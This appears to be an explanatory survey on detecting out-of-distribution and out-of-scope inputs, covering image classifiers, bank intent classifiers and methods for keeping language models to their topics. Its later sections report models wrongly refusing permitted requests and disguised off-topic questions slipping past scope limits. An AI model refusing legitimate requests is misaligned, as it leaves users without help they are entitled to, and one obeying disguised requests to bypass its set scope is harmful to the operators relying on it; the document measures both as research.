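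The second method looks one step further back. Just before a network computes its raw scores, it reduces the input to a list of numbers, its internal features. From the training examples, the developers compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and how far they vary together. For a new input with features e, the score is

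s(x) = −min over c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)′

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It resembles the leverage that chemists use, but it is measured from the centre of each class rather than from one overall centre, and it uses features the network learned rather than descriptors people chose.

The third method adds a catch-all class. The developers collect examples that fit no target class, label them all "other", and train a classifier with K + 1 labels. The classifier refuses an input when "other" gets the highest probability.

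An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose the cat-or-dog network has only two internal features, which vary independently within each class. The first averages 4 for cats and 0 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 2 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw score for cat exceeds the one for dog by 1.5 × (first feature − 2), so the second feature has no effect on the label. The squared distance from an input to a class is a² + b²/0.25, where a and b are the differences between the input's first and second features and the class averages.

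| Input | Features | Highest softmax probability | Squared distance to nearest class | Answer with a catch-all class trained on vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4, 2.5 | 0.953 (cat) | 1 | Cat |
| Aeroplane | 4, 5 | 0.953 (cat) | 36 | Other |
| Close-up of brown fur | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 4 | Cat or dog |
| Wolf | 0, 2.5 | 0.953 (dog) | 1 | Dog |

If the features are normally distributed, a softmax threshold of about 0.65 and a squared-distance limit of about 6 each accept 95% of cats and dogs. The softmax gate accepts the aeroplane and rejects the fur, which is in scope, while the distance gate rejects the aeroplane and accepts the fur. With the catch-all class, the aeroplane might get raw scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 8 for "other", which gives "other" a probability of 0.95. All three methods accept the wolf. The distance gate rejects the aeroplane only because the network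 happens to compute a second feature that it doesn't need to tell cats from dogs.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Researchers compare such gates with two measures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the AUROC as a formula, where x is a random in-distribution input and x′ a random OOD input:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′))

Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.85 and 0.50. The familiar picture scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, so the AUROC is 0.67. The calculation doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of unfamiliar inputs in daily use.

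To measure FPR@95, the tester sets the threshold so that the gate accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then reports the share of OOD inputs that the gate also accepts, so lower is better. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, under the convention that counts familiar inputs as positive. A gate that accepts 95% of all inputs at random has an FPR@95 of 95%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still let through many unfamiliar inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong image classifier on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962, but its FPR@95 was 18.8%, so it let through almost one in five unfamiliar pictures.

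### Why Li and colleagues think the scores measure the wrong thing

The wolf could be one unlucky case that a better formula would catch. Li and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. To detect an OOD input is to judge whether it comes from some distribution other than the training distribution.
2. Training on a fixed set of labels gives a network a reason to learn the features that separate those labels, and no reason to learn any others.
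3. Softmax confidence, like other scores computed from the raw scores, measures doubt between the known labels.
4. Feature distance measures how unusual the input's representation is, in terms of the features the network has learned.
5. An input from another distribution can leave no doubt between the labels and have an ordinary representation. An input from the training distribution can be doubtful or unusual.
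6. So neither kind of score answers the question in step 1, and some errors will remain whatever formula or threshold the developer picks.

Steps 3 and 4 describe what the formulas compute, and they are hard to dispute. Softmax confidence is rather good at separating a network's wrong answers from its right ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores did this. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.822 for a simple distance to the centre of the predicted class. (This distance ignores correlations between features, so it is cruder than Mahalanobis distance.) All the test pictures belonged to the ten classes, so the test did not measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs.

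The argument depends more on step 2, which is true only to a degree. Networks often learn more than they need, as the invented one did with its second feature. To measure how much more, Li and colleagues took the features of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples of both. Even this "oracle" made errors on the harder collections. The paper calls these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate what a linear one cannot, but a gate that has no unfamiliar examples is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

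Much of the remaining error occurred because Mahalanobis distance obscured useful features by combining them with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD collection raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and of plants and animals from iNaturalist, so a developer who does not know what inputs will arrive cannot know which directions to keep.

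Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap while testing a detector that measures how a network's representation shifts when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector built from familiar inputs alone matched it. Balachandran presents this result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. It suggests that the network often contains the information needed to separate the inputs, but that detectors lack a way to locate it.

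Li and colleagues argue that a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, also doesn't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), even though it avoids the classifier's features. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is OOD depends on the ratio of its probability among unfamiliar inputs to its probability among familiar ones, and the model estimates only the second.

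They illustrate this with single numbers in place of pictures. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates a number as more familiar the closer it is to 0, and its AUROC is 0.86. A detector that treats lower numbers as more familiar, even extremely low ones, reaches 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would drop to 0.08, while the first's would stay at 0.86. The second detector is therefore the better choice only if it is already known that unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher than familiar ones.

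Confidence and distance can fail to indicate whether an input is unfamiliar, but they may still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful because smoke usually accompanies fire. Tests are needed to measure how often these scores are misleading.

### What the tests found

The clearest case of overlapping features is the test with dogs from the first section, where Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance although the network was 95% accurate on its own three classes. In a companion test, Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks. It labelled clear pictures of dogs "truck" about as confidently as it did real trucks. Both tests used very few labels to make the failure visible, and a network with 1,000 labels has to learn many more features.

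Thresholding a model's own scores still often fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet and three collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. When the threshold on the softmax probability was set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD ones (the FPR@95). Three other scores computed from the networks' outputs, including the energy score, also averaged over 60%. If 100 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a softmax threshold with these rates accepts 855 of the 900 familiar inputs and about 67 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. This reduces the share of answers given to inputs that have no correct label from 10% to about 7%, but leaves 45 familiar inputs unanswered.

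A similar test on text produced even higher acceptance rates, though they are harder to interpret. The language model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, the softmax gate accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so one of them fits each pair, and accepting the pairs may have been correct.

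Combining confidence with distance did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried adding the two scores and also tried a published hybrid method. Both helped with textures on some networks but had no consistent advantage on the other collections. No score computed from a network's features can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures when those features are the same.

The same objection applies to the more integrated design in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025), which replaces softmax with a formula that makes the probability of label k proportional to (2 + q) raised to the power d × z_k. Here q counts training examples, starting with the nearest, that the model labelled correctly and gave the same label as the new input, and the count stops at the first example that fails either condition. The value of d lies between 0 and 1, and it drops to 0 when the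 input is farther from its nearest training example than any labelled calibration example is from its own. All labels then get the same probability, so an aeroplane with unusual features would get 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, but one with the features of a typical cat would still pass. Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, reports that the method handles unfamiliar text better than existing ways of calibrating softmax.

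To test a catch-all class, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on the remaining classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection. The network put bottles and cans in the catch-all class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A real project would collect more than two kinds of "other" object, but a larger collection would have the same weakness wherever it had a gap.

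Outlier exposure uses examples of unfamiliar things without adding a label. During training, the developers penalise the network for being confident about them:

L = (average loss on familiar examples) + α × (average loss on outliers)

For a familiar example, the loss is −log of the probability of the correct label. For an outlier, it is the average of −log pₖ over all K labels, which is smallest when every label gets the same probability. An outlier given probabilities of 0.953 for cat and 0.047 for dog has a loss of 1.55, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The weight α sets how much the outlier loss counts relative to the loss on familiar examples.

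Li and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, with α at 0.5. It improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, though not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the outliers used in training. But accuracy fell by over 10%, compared with ordinary training, on pictures that belonged to the ten classes but looked unusual, for example because they were blurred or came from another source. The experiment used one small network design and one set of outliers, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other settings. Some drop is plausible, though, because training a network to be unsure about strange pictures can also make it unsure about unusual pictures of familiar classes, such as a cat at night.

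Ensembles average the predictions of several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input may be unfamiliar. But the disagreement reflects how little data the networks had for learning the boundary between the known labels. If the networks are trained on more pictures of cats and dogs, their predictions become more similar, even for an unfamiliar input such as an aeroplane. Li and colleagues approximated this kind of uncertainty in a test with three classes and found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

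The worst results come from outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict numerical properties of materials rather than labels. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every detector that used no OOD examples was within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Detectors trained with OOD examples averaged only about 0.54, so in most settings the models' features apparently contained almost no information that distinguished OOD inputs from familiar ones.

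### What familiar examples alone can teach

These methods might all fail only because nobody has yet found the right one. Fang and colleagues studied whether a right one can exist in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call OOD detection learnable if some training method, given more and more familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, approaches the best result its type of model can achieve. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

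Their first result is that no method can do this if any combination may occur, mainly because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose some photographs could equally well show a wolf or a wolf-like dog. If nearly all such photographs in daily use show dogs, the gate should accept them, and if nearly all show wolves, it should refuse them. The training set contains only dogs and is the same in both cases, so any method will produce the same gate for both and be wrong in at least one.

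Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. This happens when the type of model has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) but can accept infinitely many different inputs. They also show that, without overlap, a sufficiently large standard neural network makes detection learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, but that no such network does if it is infinite. The number of possible digital pictures of a given size is finite, but for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels it has about 7,400 digits, so the guarantee means little for a training set of any realistic size.

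Other positive results are closer to practice. With finitely many possible training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result both on familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that may arrive. Detection is also learnable, under suitable conditions, when a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Such a gap probably separates the aeroplane from the familiar inputs. For near-OOD inputs such as the wolf, the researchers say detection may not be learnable, and they leave the general question open. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

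The 2024 paper extends the analysis from error rates to AUROC and again finds that detection is possible in some cases and impossible in others. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection often works reasonably well. They study a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case instead of requiring one number that suffices for all. Under this standard, several of the negative results become positive.

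The theorems are broader than Li and colleagues' argument because they cover any method that uses only familiar examples, not just scores from an ordinary classifier. They are also narrower in one respect, because a proof that no method works for every possible unfamiliar input does not show that a softmax threshold will fail on the goats at one particular farm. A developer can use knowledge about which unfamiliar inputs are likely to arrive in several ways.

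### Broad pre-training

Li and colleagues accept that detection generally improves when a classifier starts from a network already trained on a much wider range of pictures, because such a network has learned features that its final labels do not require. They compared 54 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detection. But even the oracle fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for the largest network they examined, which was trained on pictures from across the internet.

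More recently, Rozumnyi and colleagues paired 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a broadly pre-trained network that was the most accurate of the eight classifiers they compared. The table shows the best result on each of four collections.

| OOD pictures | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

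The results in the first three rows are far better than the 66.5% average in the earlier test, but they somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve. The researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, which a developer cannot do for inputs that have not arrived yet. The ImageNet-OOD result is open to further doubt because its pictures come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that EVA02-L had trained on before it learned the 1,000 labels. The pictures were therefore hardly unfamiliar to the network, even though they fell outside those labels. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in detection for networks with this history.

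The last row is the new benchmark, which Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked 50,000 ImageNet pictures and left 2,597 without a label. Among these, annotators found 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". More than half show something closely related to an ImageNet class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. All 655 had passed a human check when ImageNet was put together, so this is a deliberately hard test, and most unfamiliar inputs in daily use will be easier to detect.

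The 655 pictures also come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot succeed by noticing that a collection looks different. When the sources differ, that difference in look may account for part of a detector's success. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) splits a reported improvement in detection into two parts and finds that one disappears with a different OOD collection.

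A benchmark can also make a good detector look bad. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector meant to flag memos among scanned documents as unfamiliar. The memos were in the training set, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Very bad results should therefore be checked for benchmark errors as carefully as very good ones.

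### Listing the likely intruders

A catch-all class works when its examples resemble the inputs the classifier will receive, as in the bottles and cans example. Li and colleagues call it the most natural repair for this reason, but they consider the condition unrealistic in many settings, such as self-driving cars. A car can meet almost anything on the road, whereas a farmer can name most of the animals that walk past a camera at the edge of a maize field. DeepForestVisionV2 gained its labels for goats, cattle and dogs in much this way.

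Some newer models need only the names. An image-text model, trained on pictures with captions, can measure how well a picture matches any written phrase. To build a classifier, the developer writes down the target classes and applies softmax to the match scores. To build a gate, the developer adds a second list, of things that are not target classes, and computes

s(x) = (sum of exp(match) over target classes) / (sum of exp(match) over both lists)

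Suppose a photograph of a wolf has match scores of 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". With no second list, s(x) is 1. If the second list contains "wolf", with a match score of 7, the two sums are 155.8 and 1,252.4, and s(x) falls to 0.12. If it contains only "aeroplane", with a match score of −4, s(x) stays above 0.999 and the photograph is not flagged as unfamiliar.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several second lists with eight image-text models on their 655 pictures. The figures are averages over the eight models.

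| Second list | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words chosen to be far from the target classes | 74.6% |
| 500 likely outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the target classes, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of what the pictures show | 13.8% |

The models could evidently recognise most of the unfamiliar inputs once someone named them. Lengthening the list of close relatives with the dictionary words left the average almost unchanged, at 58.8%, because general words rarely include the one close relative that matters.

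The researchers describe the last row as a limit rather than a method because it uses the answers to the test. No developer will have a list of exactly the 522 kinds of intruder that will appear. But the gap between 58.6% and 13.8% shows how much such knowledge helps. A farmer who lists sheep, goats, cattle and dogs is better placed to name likely intruders than a language model that generates possible relatives of 1,000 classes. The farmer's list will still be incomplete, and the gate will be weakest on animals that nobody expected.

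## Language models with a fixed list of labels

A bank's chat assistant has much the same problem as the farmer's camera. Customers can type anything, but the assistant can only do the tasks its developers built. Intent classification matches each request to one of these tasks, called intents. For "what's my balance?", the classifier should return the label "balance", and other software then looks up the account.

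Suppose the assistant can pay a bill or report the amount owed, but cannot look up its due date. One customer asks "how are my sports teams doing" and another asks "what day do I have to pay my water bill?" No label fits either request, so the assistant should tell both customers that it can't help.

The sports question is easier to catch because it resembles none of the training examples. The water bill question shares "pay" and "bill" with examples of two supported tasks and differs from them mainly in asking for a date. If no supported task involves dates, the classifier probably did not learn to use that difference. Misclassifying this question could also do more harm, since the assistant might start to pay the bill.

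### CLINC150

The sports question comes from CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) because every request in earlier collections had a correct label. CLINC150 contains 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents. Paid workers wrote the requests. Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect because only about 69% of those written to be out of scope fell outside the 150 intents.

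In-scope accuracy is the share of supported requests that get the right intent. Out-of-scope recall is the share of unsupported requests that the system identifies as unsupported. The table shows both for BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained on the 150 intents.

| Gate | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all class with 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
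| Catch-all class with 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate in-or-out classifier first | 94.4% | 46.5% |

An assistant using the gate in the first row would have tried to act on 597 of the 1,000 unsupported test requests, and its in-scope accuracy of 96.9% does not reflect these errors. Rasa, an open-source toolkit for building chat assistants, had the highest recall of any system, at 66%, with an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%.

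These figures are probably optimistic for a bank. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and found that only 4 related to banking. For a harder test, they kept ten of the 15 banking intents as supported tasks and treated five similar ones, including bill due dates, as unsupported. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on five examples of each supported task and set a confidence threshold. The model caught 97.0% of CLINC150's general out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of the unsupported banking requests.

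In a second test, with 50 supported and 27 unsupported banking tasks, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each kind of request. The gap in recall was smaller, at 93.9% and 83.1%, but RoBERTa gave the right intent for 43.0% of supported requests with the threshold for unsupported banking requests, compared with 62.1% with the other threshold. Most of the extra difficulty therefore appeared as lower accuracy on requests the assistant could have handled.

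Shared words are not the only explanation. Zhang and colleagues hid the words shared by the most easily confused tasks and repeated the test. Even with "bill" and "pay" hidden, RoBERTa still labelled a request much like the water bill question as a request for the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

### IBM's method for deployed assistants

IBM sells a platform on which more than 10,000 customers, most of them with no training in machine learning, build chat assistants. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the gate that IBM deployed there. The gate uses a simple calculation because it has to train within a minute and run fast enough for the whole system to respond within 10 milliseconds.

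1. A classifier gives each intent a confidence. These confidences do not have to add up to 1.
2. A second network turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system measures the distance d from this list to the nearest stored training example, where 0 is a perfect match.
3. If the nearest example is one that the assistant's designer marked as out of scope, the system adds a constant to d.
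4. The system reduces every confidence according to the distance: final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × confidence. Here f(d) = d if d is at least 0.5, and f(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(d − 0.5))) if it is smaller. The constant a controls how quickly the reduction fades for nearby requests.
5. If the highest final confidence is below 0.2, the system treats the request as out of scope.

Suppose a is 10. The classifier gives the sports question a confidence of 0.45 for "balance", and the question's distance from the nearest example is 0.7. The final confidence is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the gate refuses it. The water bill question gets 0.80 for "bill balance" at a distance of only 0.2, so its final confidence is 0.76 and the gate accepts it. But if the designer supplied questions about due dates as out-of-scope examples, the nearest example might be one of those, at a distance of 0.1. Adding the constant of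 0.8 then raises d to 0.9 and lowers the final confidence to 0.08.

The researchers compared this method against a catch-all class on eight public collections, some of which they split by domain. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Catch-all class | IBM's method |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| Recall, all out-of-scope requests | 64.8% | 79.3% |
| Recall, requests close to a supported task | 92.8% | 80.8% |
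| Recall, unrelated requests | 32.7% | 71.4% |

Qian and colleagues describe the two methods as on par for close requests, but the catch-all class was 12 points better. It also did much better on close requests than on unrelated ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with a confidence threshold. This is because the training data included many examples of the same unsupported tasks that appeared in the test, which the model could learn much as it would any other intent, but few or no examples of unrelated requests. Close requests are therefore hard mainly when nobody has listed them, and a bank can list many of them by reading what its customers ask for.

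Both methods did worse on three collections meant to represent real business data, in which some intents had few examples. IBM's method recognised 54.9% of the out-of-scope requests in these collections, with an in-scope accuracy of 69.4%. The catch-all class recognised 41.2%, with an in-scope accuracy of 74.7%.

Before launch, IBM also ran the new gate on a random 10% of live traffic for several months without showing customers the results. For more than 85% of requests, the top confidence changed by less than 10%. This reassured IBM that the update would not disrupt existing assistants, but the check did not measure the gate's accuracy.

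### Labels in a prompt

A general-purpose language model can classify requests without training on the bank's own examples. The developer instead writes a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) used a typical prompt that describes the task, lists the intents, defines an out-of-scope label, specifies the output format and includes the earlier conversation along with the request.

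The prompt can also include criteria that define each label's target class. For example, the bank could write "bill balance: the customer wants to know the amount owed; do not use this label for due dates". A conventional classifier has to infer that boundary from examples. With a language model, the bank can state the rule in the prompt, but only testing will show whether the model applies it.

When a language model's labels are listed in its prompt, changing the label set only requires changing the prompt. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) split CLINC150's intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each. RoBERTa, trained on the first app, was 96.8% accurate there but got every request to the second app wrong, because it had none of that app's labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was given the relevant app's labels in each prompt and was 94.3%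 accurate on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

A language model can return any text, including labels that are not on the list. On ATIS, a collection of requests about flights, Claude Haiku often combined intents in plausible ways that did not match the official labels. This contributed to its lower accuracy, 84.1% compared with 95.9% for RoBERTa.

Developers can rule out such answers by constraining the output. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a permitted label to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from those. It repeats this until the label is complete.

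Suppose the permitted strings are "balance" and "transfer", and the customer asks about sports teams. Without the constraint, the model might give a probability of 0.98 to tokens that begin an apology or an explanation, 0.015 to "balance" and 0.005 to "transfer". With the constraint, "balance" rises to 0.75 and "transfer" to 0.25, so the assistant will probably report the customer's balance. Deleting the label for goats from a wildlife classifier has the same effect. Adding "none of these" to the permitted strings gives the model a correct answer to choose, but the constraint doesn't favor that answer over the others.

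The constraint also cannot fix a wrong choice between two permitted labels. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests to a voice assistant and sorted their errors into three groups: an intent from the wrong domain, the wrong intent from the right domain, and no recognisable intent. Constrained output removes only the last group. The most common error for 21 of the 41 models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Since so many models confused the same two labels, the label set is probably the cause, and adding a sentence of criteria to each label might help more than using a better model.

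### Keeping a language model to its topics

Some assistants write free text instead of returning a label, but they still need a way to decide which requests to answer. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) compares several methods. One experiment with Mistral-7B permitted six kinds of task, including summarising articles and judging whether a review is positive. The training data also contained two kinds of task to refuse, maths problems and simple program execution. The researchers then tested the model on these eight kinds of task and on two that were absent from the training data: question answering and general requests such as recipes.

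| Method | Permitted requests refused | Refused, kinds seen in training | Refused, kinds not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only: tell the model which tasks to accept | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning: train it to write "I cannot answer that" | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training: train it on pairs of better and worse responses | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers: disrupt its internal features for unwanted requests | 10% | 100% | 79% |
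| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe: a separate small classifier that reads its internal features | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning gave excellent results in the first two columns, but the model refused fewer unseen kinds of request than it did with the prompt alone. It had apparently learned to refuse maths and programs rather than everything outside the six permitted tasks. The probe refused the most unseen requests, but it also refused almost one in five permitted requests. In a second experiment, with maths and programs as the permitted tasks, the probe refused 93% of the unseen kinds and only 4% of the permitted requests, so the share of permitted requests it refuses depends heavily on the tasks.

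Fine-tuning worked much better when the refused examples were more varied. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when developers can collect many kinds of unwanted request, and Circuit Breakers when they cannot. Circuit Breakers need careful adjustment, and they make the model produce repeated words instead of a polite refusal. The researchers counted this output as a refusal, but a bank would need software to detect it and replace it with a proper message.

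The researchers also tried narrower scopes, such as summarizing only news. When the training data included examples of other kinds of summary, every method except the prompt did well at refusing them. Without those examples, the probe and the two methods with Circuit Breakers still did well, but the others were less reliable. This agrees with IBM's finding that most methods work when trained with examples of similar requests outside the scope.

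### Can a language model choose "none of these"?

A general-purpose model has an advantage over BERT because its training text covers sports, due dates and almost everything else a customer might mention. But a model can interpret a request correctly and still choose the wrong label, because whether "none of these" is the right answer also depends on which requests each label covers.

Early results on requests with no correct label were poor. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) took 1,000 requests with 77 possible banking intents and removed the correct intent from the list for each one. GPT-4 chose "none-of-them" for 1.83% of the requests when it was one of the options, and for 6.17% when the instructions mentioned it instead. GPT-4 was 69.4% accurate when the list included the correct intent, but those prompts did not offer "none-of-them", so the experiment did not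 measure how often a model would refuse a request that has a correct label. A model that always answered "none-of-them" would have had a perfect score on the requests whose correct intent was removed.

On multiple-choice questions in *None of the Others* (2025), accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5%, depending on the model, when "none of the others" was the correct answer. The paper suggests that models learn from their training text that this option is rarely right. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that the option's wording also matters. It tested GPT-3.5 on maths problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model scored 16.67% when that option read "something else" and 32.33% when it read "none of the above". These figures are weak evidence of how a newer model would handle a list of banking tasks,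 because GPT-3.5 is old and a model has to solve a maths problem before it can tell that every listed answer is wrong.

Rodrigues and Vas ran a more relevant test, which shows errors in both directions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and a trained RoBERTa all of CLINC150's test requests and let both answer "out of scope". The figures below for wrong tasks and wrong refusals are calculated from their published scores.

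| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Supported request, correct task | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Supported request, wrong task | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Supported request, wrongly refused | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Unsupported request, given a task | 14.4% | 41.9% |

Claude Haiku was far better at choosing "none of these" than GPT-4 had been in the banking test, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. It wrongly accepted about a third as many unsupported requests as RoBERTa, but it wrongly rejected more supported requests and gave more of them the wrong label. At these rates, Claude Haiku makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 20% of requests are unsupported. The share in the test was 18%, so the two models' overall accuracies were almost equal, at 88.5% for Claude Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude Haiku's training data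 may have included some of the requests.

Larger models can do better when the unsupported requests are plainly unrelated. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper. Each assistant's prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour and gave a standard refusal. The assistants received permitted questions, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions rewritten to look like permitted requests. The table shows error rates in English for some of the commercial models.

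| Model | Permitted questions refused | Exam questions not refused | Disguised exam questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |

The first three, all leading models in 2025, handled the undisguised questions well. Of the two smaller models, GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the permitted questions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to refuse most of the exam questions. A developer who measured only one kind of error could wrongly conclude that either model filters questions very reliably.

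The water bill question differs from both kinds of exam question. A disguised exam question is about an unrelated subject and someone has tried to hide that, whereas the bank's customer is asking an honest question about a bill. The permitted questions were also easy to recognise, because the researchers kept only those that all three annotators placed within the assistant's purpose. The best models' low error rates therefore apply to requests clearly inside or outside that purpose. None of these experiments measures both kinds of error for a leading model on borderline requests.

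Small changes to a prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question reminding the model to focus on its original instructions. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while wrong refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder raised the refusal rate from 37% to 94%, but wrong refusals rose from 3% to 43%. A bank that changes its prompt or its model therefore needs to retest both supported and unsupported requests, and the unsupported ones should include questions about due dates.

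## The trade-off between refusals and coverage

A bank can reduce its assistant's wrong answers by having it refuse more requests, but the assistant will then turn away more customers it could have helped. The best balance depends on how bad each outcome is. If every input has a correct label, a short calculation gives the best threshold for refusing. If some inputs are out of scope, the best threshold also depends on how many of them arrive.

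### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a refusal has a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. If a wrong answer costs the bank £50 and a refusal costs £10 because an employee has to read the request, then c is 10/50, or 0.2.

For a given input, let m be the true probability of its most likely label. The classifier can do one of two things:

- Return that label. The label is wrong with probability 1 − m, so the expected cost is 1 − m. Any other label would be wrong at least as often.
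- Refuse. The cost is c.

Refusing has a lower expected loss than answering when 1 − m > c, or equivalently when m < 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the classifier should refuse whenever m is below 0.8. This rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input, so no other way of choosing refusals can have a lower average loss. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace the result, known as Chow's rule, to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

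Under this rule, a classifier with two labels should never refuse if the penalty for a refusal is at least half the penalty for an error, because m is never below 0.5.

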